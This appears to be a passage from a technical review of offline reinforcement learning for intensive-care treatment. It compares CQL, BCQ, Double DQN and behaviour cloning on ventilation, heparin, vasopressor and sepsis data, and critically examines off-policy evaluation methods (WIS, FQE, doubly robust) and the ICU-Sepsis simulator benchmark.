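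Kondrup's team then estimated each policy's value, counting only the reward for survival. The physicians scored 0.502, behaviour cloning 0.572, CQL 0.729, and CQL with the intermediate reward 0.743. If the evaluation barely discounts the final reward, a value v corresponds to a survival rate of (1 + v)/2, so these scores correspond to survival rates of 75%, 79%, 86% and 87%. The best CQL policy would then save 12 more patients in 100 than the physicians did, which would be a very large effect from changing three ventilator settings.

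That conversion depends on the discount factor used in the evaluation, which neither the preprint nor the version that Kondrup and colleagues published in 2023 states. It cannot have been the 0.75 chosen for training, which reduces a reward at the end of an 18-window record almost to zero. At 0.75, even if every patient survived, the typical record would have to last about three windows for the physicians to average 0.502. The evaluation must have used a value near 1. At 0.99, the physicians' score would correspond to about 80% survival over full-length records.

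The policies were therefore trained on one objective and scored on another. The comparison among them is still fair because all were scored the same way, but the mismatch makes it hard to explain why CQL without the intermediate reward has an estimated value 0.157 above that of cloning. With γ at 0.75, survival shifts that policy's Q-values in the first window by less than 0.01, which is tiny next to a penalty with a weight of 0.1. Its early choices must therefore depend largely on what physicians usually did, so any real improvement has to come from the last day or so of the three.

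Cloning copies the physicians, yet it scores 0.07 higher than they do. Always making the physicians' most likely choice may be slightly better than their varied practice. The gap may also come from the measurement, because the physicians' score is based on recorded outcomes, while the other three come from a neural network that may overestimate them. In that case, part of CQL's lead over the physicians is an artefact too.

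The intermediate reward added only 0.014. It is based on changes in APACHE II, a severity score that rises as patients get sicker. The printed formula rewards the learner when the score goes up, which is the opposite of what the team describes and is probably a misprint.

Double DQN scored above 1, although a policy under which every patient survives would score only 1. Kondrup's team also analyzed outliers separately, defined as the quarter of patients who had at least one measurement in the top or bottom 1% when ventilation began. For these patients, Double DQN's score exceeded 1 by more, while CQL's stayed below 1 and hardly changed. The scores come from FQE, whose network was itself extrapolating to settings that physicians rarely used. Double DQN's score is therefore evidence that its recommendations lie outside the data, but it can't be used to estimate how the patients would have fared.

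### Adding BCQ to the ventilation comparison

In *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) added BCQ to the comparison and trained all three methods on 11,585 patients from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. They used only MIMIC-IV patients from 2013 onwards so that nobody appears twice. Their policies choose five ventilator settings every two hours, with 13,440 possible combinations. The data contain about 497,000 two-hour windows, an average of 37 per combination across all patient states, so most combinations must be very rare in any one state. The reward combines 90-day survival with changes in APACHE II and in driving pressure (the pressure each breath adds, which indicates strain on the lungs).

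The team's method, T-CQL, is a variant of CQL. Its network takes the patient's recent history as input along with the current state, and the penalty grows when the network's outputs vary a lot across that history, which the team takes as a sign of uncertainty. The table gives the FQE scores and the results of a test on 98 simulated patients modelled on patients in Aachen. The last column shows how often each policy kept blood oxygen, carbon dioxide and peak airway pressure within safe limits.

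| Policy | FQE score | Within safe limits, simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 ± 0.01 | 43.9% |
| Double DQN | excluded | 22.4% |
| BCQ | 0.63 ± 0.09 | 41.8% |
| CQL | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 34.7% |
| T-CQL | 0.87 ± 0.05 | 48.0% |

Double DQN's value estimates again rose above 1 on unusual patients, so Yu's team left it out of the FQE comparison. The estimates from BCQ, CQL and T-CQL all stayed below 1. This repeats the DeepVent finding on a larger set of patients and settings, and shows that BCQ's filter prevents overestimation as well as CQL's penalty does.

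In the FQE test on the records, CQL scored higher than BCQ, and both scored higher than the clinicians. In the simulator the order was reversed, with the clinicians first, then BCQ, then CQL. Yu and colleagues see this as a failure of FQE. But the two tests also measure different things. FQE mainly reflects 90-day survival, while the simulator checks short-term gas exchange and pressure, so a policy could do well on one and badly on the other. The differences in the simulator are also small. The percentages match whole numbers out of 98, so BCQ's lead over CQL would be seven simulated patients, and T-CQL's lead over the clinicians would be four.

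T-CQL, the learned policy with the best results, also made the recommendations closest to the clinicians'. It favoured a PEEP of 5 to 10 and moderate pressure support, while Double DQN tended towards extreme values.

### When BCQ raises the dose

The filter doesn't always keep BCQ close to average practice. In the 2024 heparin study, Lim and colleagues trained BCQ, DQN, Double DQN and dueling DQN on 1,911 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III. Heparin prevents blood clots, but too much causes bleeding. Doctors adjust the dose using the aPTT, a laboratory test of how many seconds the blood takes to clot. The policy chooses one of six doses every hour, for up to 72 hours. The reward each hour is near +1 if the aPTT is between 60 and 100 seconds and near −1 otherwise. The WIS scores on the 20% of data held out for testing were as follows.

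| BCQ | Dueling DQN | Double DQN | DQN | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.48 | 1.58 | 0.14 | 0.12 | −2.47 |

With γ at 0.99, a patient who spent all 72 hours in the target range would score about 51. Each hour moved from outside the range to inside it gains two points, so BCQ's 6-point advantage over the clinicians is equivalent to roughly three more hours in the range. A gain of that size is plausible for a better dosing rule, unlike the survival gain claimed for DeepVent.

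The scores come from the highest-performing version of each method. Lim's team assessed the policies every 200 episodes over 100,000 episodes of training, so each had about 500 chances to produce a good score. Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the results of every learned policy relative to the clinicians, who have only one score, and it inflates the results of erratic methods most. BCQ's results varied least across five random starts, so selection probably does not explain its lead over the DQN methods. In the training curves, BCQ also settled into a steady range and consistently scored higher than the others.

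The policy's recommendations and inputs are more troubling. BCQ recommended higher doses of heparin more often than the clinicians did, and Lim's team call its strategy aggressive. The reward treats an aPTT just above the range exactly like one just below it, though the first means a risk of bleeding and the second a risk of clots. The team also used the aPTT only to compute the reward and left it out of the patient's state, so the policy doses heparin without the test result that doctors use to set the dose.

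This also weakens the filter. BCQ's clinician model G has to predict the dose without the aPTT or the previous dose, so it probably spreads its probability over many options. The five non-zero dose levels each cover a fifth of the recorded doses, which widens the spread further. With τ at 0.3, most doses would then pass the filter in most states, and BCQ would choose among them by Q-value.

Chun's May 2026 master's thesis on vasopressors reports an even larger shift. Chun trained cloning, CQL and BCQ on 54,551 first intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, divided into about 5.6 million hourly windows. The reward favours adequate, stable blood pressure in the short term, not survival. In the table, dose level zero means no drug, and the spread (entropy) is higher when a policy divides its choices more evenly among levels.

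| Policy | Mean dose level | Spread of choices | FQE score | WIS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.76 | 1.15 | not defined | not defined |
| Cloning | 0.77 | 1.16 | −98.0 | not reported |
| CQL | 0.76 | 1.15 | −97.7 | −0.01 |
| BCQ | 2.10 | 0.67 | −107.0 | −0.94 |

CQL's choices are almost indistinguishable from the clinicians'. BCQ's mean dose level is nearly three times theirs, in a cohort where only 18% of stays involved a vasopressor. Chun describes BCQ's departures as conservative because the method avoids the rarest high doses, but giving a moderate dose to many patients who would normally get none isn't clinically conservative.

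The most likely cause is BCQ's short training. CQL ran for 100,000 steps and BCQ for only 10,000, with 256 records per step. BCQ therefore trained on about 2.6 million records, less than half of the hourly windows in the cohort. Early in training, BCQ's filter still allows nearly every dose, so the method is close to Double DQN. Chun took the settings mostly from earlier papers instead of tuning them. The result is a poor guide to what a fully trained BCQ does on these patients, though it does show how easily the filter's protection can fail.

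WIS and FQE are both meant to estimate the total reward a policy would earn, yet they give CQL −0.01 and −97.7 respectively. Chun concludes that neither separates the policies reliably, and puts more trust in the policies' behaviour.

### Do the constrained policies do more than imitate?

A policy that matches the clinicians' overall mix of doses may still disagree with them about individual patients. The ventilation studies and Chun's thesis mostly compare these mixes. Wanjari uses stricter measures on sepsis patients: how often the policy picks the clinician's exact treatment in the same window, how much probability it gives to that treatment, and how far its distribution of choices is from the clinicians'. In the sepsis data of Nambiar's team, CQL picked the clinician's exact treatment less than a third of the time, which is less agreement than the ventilator results suggest.

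A learned policy can easily differ from clinicians' decisions without improving on them. Behaviour cloning, which imitates clinicians, is the baseline for judging whether the differences help. Three of the studies trained both CQL and behaviour cloning and reported numbers for each.

The third of these, *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (Bansal and Sharma, 2025), uses MIMIC-IV to study policies that balance survival against length of stay. Its baselines are cloning, CQL and Double DQN. CQL and Double DQN, which learn from rewards, were trained with equal weight on both goals. The short paper doesn't report the number of patients or list the treatments. The table uses its results for equal weights.

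| Study and score | Cloning | CQL | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kondrup and colleagues, FQE | 0.572 | 0.729 | above 1 |
| Chun, FQE | −98.0 | −97.7 | not tested |
| Bansal and Sharma, FQE | 0.565 | 0.546 | 0.571 |
| Bansal and Sharma, WIS | 0.475 | 0.883 | 0.664 |

CQL clearly beats cloning in the first row, roughly ties with it in the second and loses slightly in the third. The fourth row uses the same policies and patients as the third, but CQL wins by a wide margin. Among the three baselines in the benchmark, Double DQN is the best and CQL the worst under FQE, while CQL is the best and cloning the worst under WIS.

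Bansal and Sharma scored every policy under eleven weightings, from length of stay alone to survival alone. As the weight moves to survival, cloning's WIS score falls steadily from 0.904 to 0.045, while CQL's stays at 0.883 and Double DQN's at 0.664. The paper attributes the constant scores to the baselines' training on a single fixed trade-off. But a fixed policy should still score differently when the goal changes, as cloning does, and CQL's FQE score drops from 0.590 to 0.502. A likelier explanation is that WIS gave nearly all the weight to a few patients who happened to have the same return on both goals, which would mean that CQL's large lead depends on those few patients.

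The insulin data give CQL more support. In *Insulin4RL*, Frost and Harris (June 2026) released a dataset of 12,209 MIMIC-IV patients who received insulin by infusion, with about 376,000 decisions. Most studies divide the records into equal time windows, but this dataset has one decision for each blood glucose measurement, whenever a nurse took it. The policy can leave the infusion alone, stop it, or change the rate by one of 14 amounts. Frost and Harris trained cloning, CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL), but not BCQ or DQN.

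The cloning model predicted clinicians' decisions well. It was best at predicting when they would stop the infusion and worst at predicting when they would leave it unchanged, which suggests that clinicians differ most about when to make no change. Under FQE, CQL and IQL both scored higher than cloning and the clinicians, and IQL scored highest. The FQE estimates for the clinicians and for cloning were also close to the rewards patients actually received, which is reassuring about FQE. But this check is possible only for policies that behave like the clinicians, so it doesn't extend to the CQL policy that appears to be better.

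Frost and Harris also trained each method with two discount rules. One discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.95 at every decision, regardless of the time elapsed, and the other by 0.999 per minute. The two are equal when decisions are about 51 minutes apart. After a four-hour gap, the first rule weights the next reward at 95% and the second at 79%. With the same patients, network and penalty, the two versions of CQL learned policies with different estimated returns. If a study compares CQL with another method under a single discount rule, the difference it finds may therefore partly reflect the rule.

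Of the studies here, only Chun's thesis includes both BCQ and cloning, and in it BCQ scored below cloning after its short training. Lim's team and Yu's team trained no cloning policy, so their results don't show how much of BCQ's gain over the clinicians comes from imitation.

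## Can a policy be scored without treating anyone?

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates the value of one policy from data gathered under another. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) explains it with sepsis care as the example. Two such methods, weighted importance sampling (WIS) and fitted Q evaluation (FQE), gave Chun's CQL policy scores so far apart that they cannot both be right. A third method, doubly robust estimation, combines WIS and FQE.

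### Weighted importance sampling

WIS gives each recorded patient a weight that reflects how much likelier their treatment would have been under the new policy than under the clinicians'. The score is the weighted average of the patients' actual outcomes. For patient i, with T_i windows and total discounted reward G_i,

$$w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}|s_{i,t})}{\beta(a_{i,t}|s_{i,t})},\qquad \hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

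where π is the new policy and β the behaviour policy. Suppose the new policy gives everyone the low dose from the four-dose example, which clinicians chose 30% of the time. A patient who received it in two consecutive windows has a weight of 1/0.3², or about 11. A patient who received anything else in either window has a weight of zero.

Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights, which keeps the score between the worst and best recorded outcomes. Its estimates therefore vary less than those of ordinary importance sampling, which divides by the number of patients, but they are somewhat biased in small samples.

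The main problem is that most stays get a weight of zero. A policy might recommend one fixed treatment per state and agree with the clinician in 70% of windows. If agreement is independent across windows, the chance of agreeing in all 18 is 0.7 to the power 18, or 0.16%. In a MIMIC-IV study from August 2026 with 36,872 stays, about 60 would match in every window, and the rest would not count.

| Agreement per window | Share of patients who match in all 18 windows | Patients out of 36,872 |
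|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15% | 5,534 |
| 80% | 1.8% | 664 |
| 70% | 0.16% | 60 |
| 60% | 0.01% | 4 |
| 50% | 0.0004% | 0.1 |

Matching patients don't all count equally either, because those who received rarer treatments have larger weights. The *effective sample size* (ESS) measures how many patients the score really rests on:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Sixty patients with equal weights give an effective sample size (ESS) of 60. If one patient has ten times the weight of each of the others, the ESS drops to about 30. Volkers, Smit and Krijthe, in *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, use the ESS to judge whether importance sampling can be trusted for a ventilation policy that differs greatly from clinical practice.

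Researchers usually soften the policy before scoring it. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) has the policy follow its recommendation 90% of the time and act like the clinicians the other 10%. A mismatch then multiplies a patient's weight by 0.1 instead of zero. In the example with 70% agreement, this raises the ESS from about 60 to about 170. The score then applies to the softened policy, which differs slightly from the one a hospital would use.

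In real records, a policy's agreement with clinicians is not independent from window to window, which leaves more data for scoring it. Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, trained BCQ on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and got a policy that agreed with clinicians 62% of the time. If agreement were independent, fewer than one of the 2,894 test patients would be expected to match the policy over 18 windows, but the effective sample size (ESS) was 178. Softening the policy may account for some of the difference, but agreement probably also clusters in stable patients who need little treatment and whose treatment hardly changes. If so, weighted importance sampling (WIS) relies mostly on mild cases and provides the least information about the very sick patients for whom dosing matters most.

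### The clinicians' habits are an estimate too

The denominators in the weights come from a model of the clinicians' behaviour. If that model puts the probability of the recorded treatment 10% too low in each of 18 windows, the patient's weight is 6.7 times too large. Luo and colleagues found that the model they used was least accurate where it gave small probabilities, which produce the largest weights when they are in the denominator. The patients who count most towards the score are therefore often those whose weights are most likely to be wrong.

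In the August 2026 study, the ESS was 50.1 with one way of estimating the clinicians' behaviour and 4.0 with another. The learned policy scored 50.8 under WIS and 46.8 under FQE, against a reference value of 38.2. If the study used the customary reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, the WIS estimate would have a standard error of about 12 points with an ESS of 50, which is as large as the apparent gain, and over 40 points with an ESS of 4.

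A higher ESS does not prove that the model of the clinicians is better. Sun and Tang compared a neural network with a nearest-neighbour model, which estimates each treatment's probability from what clinicians did for the most similar patients. They used the nearest-neighbour model for all their reported scores because the network yielded a low ESS. They set the number of neighbours to five times the square root of the number of windows, which would be about 870 neighbours for a set of 30,000 windows. Averaging over that many windows rarely produces very small probabilities, so it avoids very large weights even when a treatment really was very unlikely for a particular patient.

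Luo's team also tried *calibration*, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match observed frequencies. It pushed more probabilities towards 0 and 1 and made the largest weights larger, though the team had expected it to help, as earlier work had suggested.

### Fitted Q evaluation

FQE avoids weights altogether. It trains a Q-function for a policy that is already fixed, using the target

$$y=r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,Q(s',a')$$

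This is the Q-learning target with the maximum replaced by the policy's own choice. Each round of training fits the network to targets computed from the previous round. The score is the average value that the final network $\hat Q^{\pi}$ gives to the m patients' first recorded states:

$$\hat V_{\text{FQE}}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_a\pi(a|s_{j,1})\,\hat Q^{\pi}(s_{j,1},a)$$

Every patient contributes to the estimate, including those whose care differed from the policy in every window. Each round extends the network's predictions one window further ahead, so when the only reward is survival at the end, five rounds can't carry that reward back to the start of an 18-window record.

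FQE typically fails by extrapolating. If the policy recommends the high dose in the next state, the target uses the network's value for that dose, whether or not the records support it. Removing the maximum means that FQE no longer selects overrated treatments itself, but an unconstrained policy has already selected them. It recommends the high dose because one network, trained on these patients, put its value at 0.90 instead of 0.20. A second network trained on similar patients is likely to make a similar mistake, which is probably why FQE gave Double DQN's ventilator policy an impossible score in Kondrup's study.

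A score outside the range of possible returns is a warning that the estimate is wrong. Clipping the targets to that range is a common safeguard that makes training more stable, and Tang and Wiens (2021) use it in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. But it also removes the warning, so an overrated policy would get an excellent score that looks legitimate.

The confidence intervals around FQE scores give little warning either. For several sepsis policies, Sun and Tang report a score of 95.30 out of 100 with an interval of about 95.4 to 95.7, which does not contain the score. An interval this narrow probably reflects only which patients were sampled and leaves out errors in the network. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) averages three FQE models trained from different starting points to reduce random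 error. It also keeps them separate from the model that helps to choose treatments, so that the policy is not graded by the network that shaped it. Averaging cannot, however, supply outcomes for treatments that clinicians did not give.

### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation begins with a model's prediction and corrects it with what happened to real patients. Working backwards from the end of a patient's record, it computes

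$$v_t=\hat V^{\pi}(s_t)+\rho_t\Big(r_t+\gamma\,v_{t+1}-\hat Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\Big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\beta(a_t|s_t)}$$

and averages the value at the first window over all patients. The bracket is the difference between the patient's actual course and the model's prediction, and the importance ratio ρ weights it.

Suppose that, in a single window, the policy gives everyone the low dose, which saves 55% of patients, but the model predicts 90%. Clinicians gave this dose to 30% of patients, so those patients have a ratio of 1/0.3 and everyone else has a ratio of zero. The average correction is 0.3 × (1/0.3) × (0.55 − 0.90) = −0.35, which lowers the estimate from 0.90 to the correct 0.55. If the model had been right and the 30% figure wrong, the average correction would have been zero and the estimate still correct. The method is called doubly robust because it needs only the model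 or the treatment probability to be right, not both.

When both the model's prediction and the estimated clinicians' probabilities are wrong, the errors multiply. If the researcher believes that clinicians gave the low dose 60% of the time, the correction halves and the estimate is 0.725. When a treatment is rare, the estimate can also depend on very few patients. If 2 of 100 patients received the high dose, each has a ratio of 50. The model's prediction then cancels out, and the estimate for a policy that always gives the high dose is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether none, one or both survived. Over many windows the ratios multiply, as they do in WIS. The 2026 language-model study therefore sets a minimum of 0.0001 for the clinicians' probabilities, but a single window can still multiply a weight by up to 10,000.

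Weighted methods can fail because their weights vary wildly, and FQE can fail because its network extrapolates, so a policy that scores well under both has better support than one with a single good score. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which simulates sepsis patients with a generative model, makes a similar case for combining WIS with simulation. WIS becomes noisy when a policy diverges from clinicians, while simulation depends on the accuracy of the simulator. Agreement between FQE and a doubly robust score is weaker evidence when the doubly robust formula uses the same FQE model, because a mistake in that model affects both.

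### Why constrained policies are easier to score

All three estimators work best for policies that resemble clinical practice, and BCQ and CQL are designed to produce such policies. BCQ also caps the weights. If clinicians gave the most common treatment to 60% of patients in a state and τ is 0.3, BCQ permits only treatments with a probability above 18%, so no ratio in that state can exceed 5.6. An unconstrained method that picks a treatment given to 2% of patients has a ratio of 50. The cap holds only if the evaluation uses the same model of the clinicians as BCQ's filter. CQL has no such cap, but its penalty usually keeps the policy near common treatments, which also helps FQE because the records contain more examples of them.

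How easily a policy can be scored does not show how good it is. The clinicians' own policy has the highest possible ESS because it gives every patient a weight of 1, yet it offers no improvement on current practice. A policy that departs from practice would have a tiny ESS and an unreliable FQE score whether it saved many more lives or was dangerous. Rejecting such a policy for lack of overlap with the records means that the records are insufficient to judge it, and is not evidence that the policy is worse.

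Comparisons between constrained and unconstrained methods are therefore lopsided. If Double DQN gets a higher WIS score than BCQ but has an ESS of only 3, the higher score means almost nothing. If the researchers then exclude Double DQN and report that BCQ beat the clinicians, BCQ is the winner partly because of a rule about which policies they can evaluate. That rule is sensible for approving a policy for use on patients, since nobody should act on an unsupported score, but it doesn't show which algorithm learned the better treatment.

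### A sanity check with 17,550 evaluations

Luo and colleagues tested how much the scores could be trusted, using the sepsis patients from MIMIC-III with the usual windows and dose combinations. Their ten policies were DQN, CQL, BCQ, IQL, behaviour cloning and five crude rules that no doctor would follow, such as choosing doses at random, giving no drug and giving the maximum. They trained the learned policies with three rewards and five random starts, and scored every policy on nine measures in the whole test set and 12 subgroups, for a total of 17,550 evaluations (10 × 3 × 5 × 9 × 13).

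The table shows results on the whole test set under a reward based on NEWS2, a bedside early-warning score. In each window the learner loses between 0 and 1 point, depending on how abnormal the patient's vital signs are, and it loses another point if the patient dies. Scores closer to zero are better. F1 measures agreement with the clinicians' doses on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Policy | WIS | Doubly robust | Agreement (F1) |
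|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | −3.79 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| CQL | −4.10 | −0.71 | 0.33 |
| BCQ | −4.58 | −1.54 | 0.23 |
| IQL | −5.83 | −0.51 | 0.34 |
| Behaviour cloning | −4.22 | −0.36 | 0.31 |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 | 0.20 |
| No drug | −4.58 | −1.55 | 0.20 |
| Maximum dose | −4.62 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Clinicians (recorded outcomes) | −4.39 | | |

Random dosing has a better WIS score than the clinicians and CQL, and a much better one than BCQ. DQN scores slightly better than random dosing, and a crude rule called "weight", with an F1 of 0, scores best of all at −3.78. Random dosing of fluids and vasopressors would harm patients, so something is wrong with the scores. The crude rules are included to test the estimator. If it ranks them above doctors, its ranking of the serious methods cannot be trusted either.

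The formula explains how random dosing could win. A policy that chooses each of the 25 combinations with a probability of 4% gives a window a ratio of 0.06 if the clinician's choice had a probability of 70%, and a ratio of 20 if it had a probability of 0.2%. The patients with the most unusual treatment dominate the score, and if a few of them happened to recover quickly, random dosing looks excellent. (The random rule's F1 is odd too. Uniform random choices among 25 combinations should score below 0.1, so the rule was either not uniform or the figure is wrong.)

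BCQ, giving no drug, and a rule that alternates between doses all have the same WIS score to two decimal places. The doubly robust scores of BCQ and no drug also differ by only 0.01, and their vasopressor doses are about equally far from the clinicians'. BCQ therefore probably learned to give little or nothing in most states, which the filter encourages when no drug is the most common choice. The alternating rule's matching WIS score is harder to explain, since its doubly robust score of −0.54 is quite different. The three WIS scores most likely match because the same few patients supply nearly all the weight in each.

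The doubly robust estimates are worse. They are −0.19 for the maximum-dose policy and −0.14 for DQN, whereas the patients in the records lost 4.39 points on average. No treatment could plausibly eliminate almost all the abnormal readings of intensive-care patients, least of all the highest dose for everyone. The team concluded that the method was not robust in practice because both the model of the clinicians and the value model were inaccurate. When the reward was survival, the value model's largest errors came at high predicted values, which the team interpreted as a failure to distinguish patients who live from those who die.

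The F1 scores in the table are still informative because they are computed directly from real decisions. DQN's recommendations matched clinicians' decisions poorly, while CQL's and IQL's matched them about as closely as behaviour cloning did. But neither CQL's higher F1 nor DQN's higher WIS shows which policy would save more patients. CQL's WIS score also varied by ±1.43 between random starts, which is more than the gap between its score and that of every other policy in the table except IQL. DQN's varied by only ±0.01, but that figure covers the randomness of training and not the choice of patients, so the score could still depend on a handful of them.

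The ranking also changed with the reward when Luo's team counted how often each policy came first. DQN came first most often under the NEWS2 reward, and CQL did under a reward for survival alone. Under a reward based on organ failure, behaviour cloning beat every reinforcement learning method. A study with only one reward and one estimator could have reached almost any of these conclusions.

The team did find subgroups in which reinforcement learning seemed to help. Among patients who quickly moved out of danger but whose condition fluctuated, CQL scored −1.90 under WIS, compared with −3.01 for cloning and −3.41 for the clinicians, and agreed with clinicians slightly more often than cloning did. The team presents this as a sign that CQL can individualise treatment. But they defined the subgroup by how the early-warning score changed during the stay, which a doctor cannot know at the start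 and which treatment affects. It is also one of 12 subgroups, so the result may be partly due to chance.

### Choosing the threshold, the penalty and the stopping point

Researchers can also use off-policy evaluation to choose BCQ's τ, CQL's α and when to stop training. The scores don't need to be accurate for this, as long as they rank the candidates correctly.

The learner's own Q-values are unsuitable for scoring a policy, because choosing the version with the highest values would favour unconstrained Q-learning. In CQL, a larger α lowers the Q-values by design, so this rule would favour α = 0. In BCQ, a lower τ means the maximum is taken over more treatments, which tends to raise the values, so the rule would tend to favour τ = 0.

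Tang and Wiens tested how well off-policy evaluation ranks policies, using a simulator of sepsis patients in which they could compute each policy's true value. They simulated 10,000 patients for training and another 10,000 for validation, all treated at random. They trained 96 versions of fitted Q-iteration with different network sizes, learning rates and numbers of training rounds, and scored each on the validation patients. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated scores and the true values, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

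| Estimator | Rank correlation with true value |
|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| WIS | 0.74 |
| Simulation in a model learned from the data | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 |
| The learner's own Q-values or training error | below 0.3 |

FQE ordered the policies best, and combining it with importance weights made the ordering worse than either FQE or WIS alone. Individual scores were still unreliable. WIS, for example, gave policies with a positive true value almost any score from −1 to 1. But the best policy was usually among the five or ten with the highest scores for every estimator.

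FQE has to train a new series of networks for every candidate, which can take longer than training the policies. Tang and Wiens therefore propose scoring all candidates with WIS, which takes little compute, and then ranking only the best with FQE. When it kept 24 of the 96 candidates, this method chose policies as good as or better than those chosen by FQE alone. With only 500 validation patients, it did worse than FQE alone because WIS was too noisy to select the right candidates for the second stage.

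These results come from favourable conditions, because random treatment covers every option in every state, but clinicians do not treat at random. When the team scored policies on data from a nearly optimal policy that explored little, the policies it chose were generally slightly worse. The team also tuned ordinary, unconstrained fitted Q-iteration, so the study did not test the choice of τ or α. Tang and Wiens expect the approach to work for choosing τ and α, provided the evaluation also rules out rare treatments.

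Later work used the same idea to choose τ on real records. Tang and colleagues saved BCQ policies every 100 training steps, up to 10,000, for several values of τ. Among those with an ESS of at least 200 on the validation patients, they chose the one with the highest WIS score, which had τ = 0.5. On the test patients it scored 91.6 out of 100, with a standard error of 2.1, while the clinicians scored 90.3, a difference well within the error. This version of BCQ estimates the effects of fluids and vasopressors separately and adds them up, so that it can learn about rare combinations from common ones. A standard BCQ agreed with clinicians equally often, but it almost never recommended more than 500 mL of fluid per window, although guidelines call for such volumes in critically ill patients. Neither the ESS nor the rate of agreement would have shown this difference in fluid doses.

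The minimum ESS reduces the risk of choosing a policy whose high score is due to luck. Sun and Tang trained BCQ with eight thresholds and five random starts on 18,377 stays, of which 5.9% ended in death, with a reward of 100 for survival and 0 for death. Among their candidates, the WIS score was close to 100 when the ESS was small and fell as the ESS rose. Chance would produce this pattern, because ten patients picked at random from this cohort would all survive 54% of the time, so a policy scored on about ten patients has about an even chance of a perfect score. Without a minimum ESS, choosing the highest score would favor policies that match very few patients.

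Requiring a minimum ESS on the validation patients doesn't guarantee a reliable score on new ones. On the test patients, the ESS fell below the minimum in 9 of 16 comparisons for policies whose BCQ filter used a neural network, but in only 2 of 16 for those whose filter used the nearest-neighbour model. One of the neural-network policies had the best WIS score in its group, 96.9, with an ESS of 2.2. With 4-hour windows in both training and testing, the nearest-neighbour version scored 94.9 (interval 92.5 to 96.7), compared with 94.1 for the clinicians. Shorter windows lower the ESS because they add decisions on which a policy can differ from the clinicians. On validation data, the ESS reached over 350 with 8-hour windows but at most 80 with 1-hour windows.

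Sun and Tang set a different minimum ESS for each window length, from 40 for hourly data to 275 for 8-hour data, and acknowledge that they chose these values by hand because there is no standard. The choice particularly affects BCQ. A stricter threshold τ keeps the policy closer to the clinicians and so raises the ESS, which means that a high minimum favours a strict threshold. The selected τ therefore depends partly on the number of test patients and the window length, as well as on which doses work.

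## Which method wins where the true outcome can be computed?

A simulator removes the main difficulty of off-policy evaluation because researchers can run a finished policy on thousands of simulated patients, even when it chooses treatments that no clinician would, and count how many survive. Tang and Wiens used one to test which estimators rank policies correctly. The result is exact for the simulated patients but applies to real ones only as far as the simulator resembles them. Some simulators consist of equations written by experts. Others learn from hospital records how patients respond, and these lack information about the same rare treatments that mislead an offline learner.

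### A sepsis benchmark made from MIMIC-III

*ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) is a benchmark built from the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients, and anyone can download it without applying for access to patient data. It follows the AI Clinician's method, including its 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. The current version has 713 patient states, plus end states for survival and death. For each state and treatment, a table gives the probability of moving to every other state. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, without discounting, so a policy's value is the share of simulated patients who survive under it.

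The records supply rows only for the 2,238 supported state-treatment pairs, those with more than 20 cases. The other 15,587 rows must also be filled in because a learner may try any treatment in any state. By default, an unsupported treatment gets the average effect of the supported treatments in the same state. For example, if 80%, 70% and 60% of patients survive after a state's three supported treatments, then 70% survive after each of the other 22.

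Under this rule, a policy that picks among the 25 treatments at random keeps 78% of the simulated patients alive, the same share as the clinicians, while the best possible policy saves 88%. Choudhary and colleagues explain that doctors rarely make poor decisions, so the records contain mostly reasonable treatments and the benchmark can simulate only those. They intend the benchmark for testing algorithms and warn against drawing conclusions about care from it.

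The rule also makes the benchmark a poor test of BCQ and CQL, which are designed to guard against choosing treatments the records don't support. Alif and colleagues proved that replacing a policy's unsupported treatments with randomly chosen supported ones leaves its value exactly the same. An unsupported treatment in the benchmark is therefore no worse than a random supported one, whereas in a real intensive-care unit an untried dose may be worse than all the usual ones.

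### Two rules that bracket the truth

The benchmark's software offers a second rule, under which a patient dies on receiving any unsupported treatment. Neither rule is realistic, but together they limit what a policy's true value can be. A simulated patient's course up to the first unsupported treatment depends only on the rows estimated from records, so it is the same under every rule. Let *p* be the share of patients who get at least one unsupported treatment, and let V_death be the policy's value under the death rule, which is the share of patients who survive without getting one. The true value V then satisfies

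$$V_{\text{death}}\;\le\;V\;\le\;V_{\text{death}}+p$$

At the lower end, everyone who got an unsupported treatment dies. At the upper end, they all survive.

The averaging rule gives a lower ceiling, V_mean, under an assumption that Alif's team call *no hidden benefit*: giving an unsupported treatment once, and then returning to the policy, is no better than giving an average supported treatment instead. Replacing each unsupported treatment with the average of the supported ones then cannot leave the patient worse off, so V_mean cannot be below the true value. The assumption fails if clinicians neglect a treatment that works. The benchmark cannot reveal this failure because it lacks the outcomes that would show it.

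BCQ gives 13.3% of its simulated patients at least one unsupported treatment, and 70.5% of all patients survive without receiving one. Its value must therefore lie between 0.705, if none of the 13.3% survive, and 0.838, if all of them do. Under the averaging rule, about 73% of them survive, which lowers the upper bound to 0.802.

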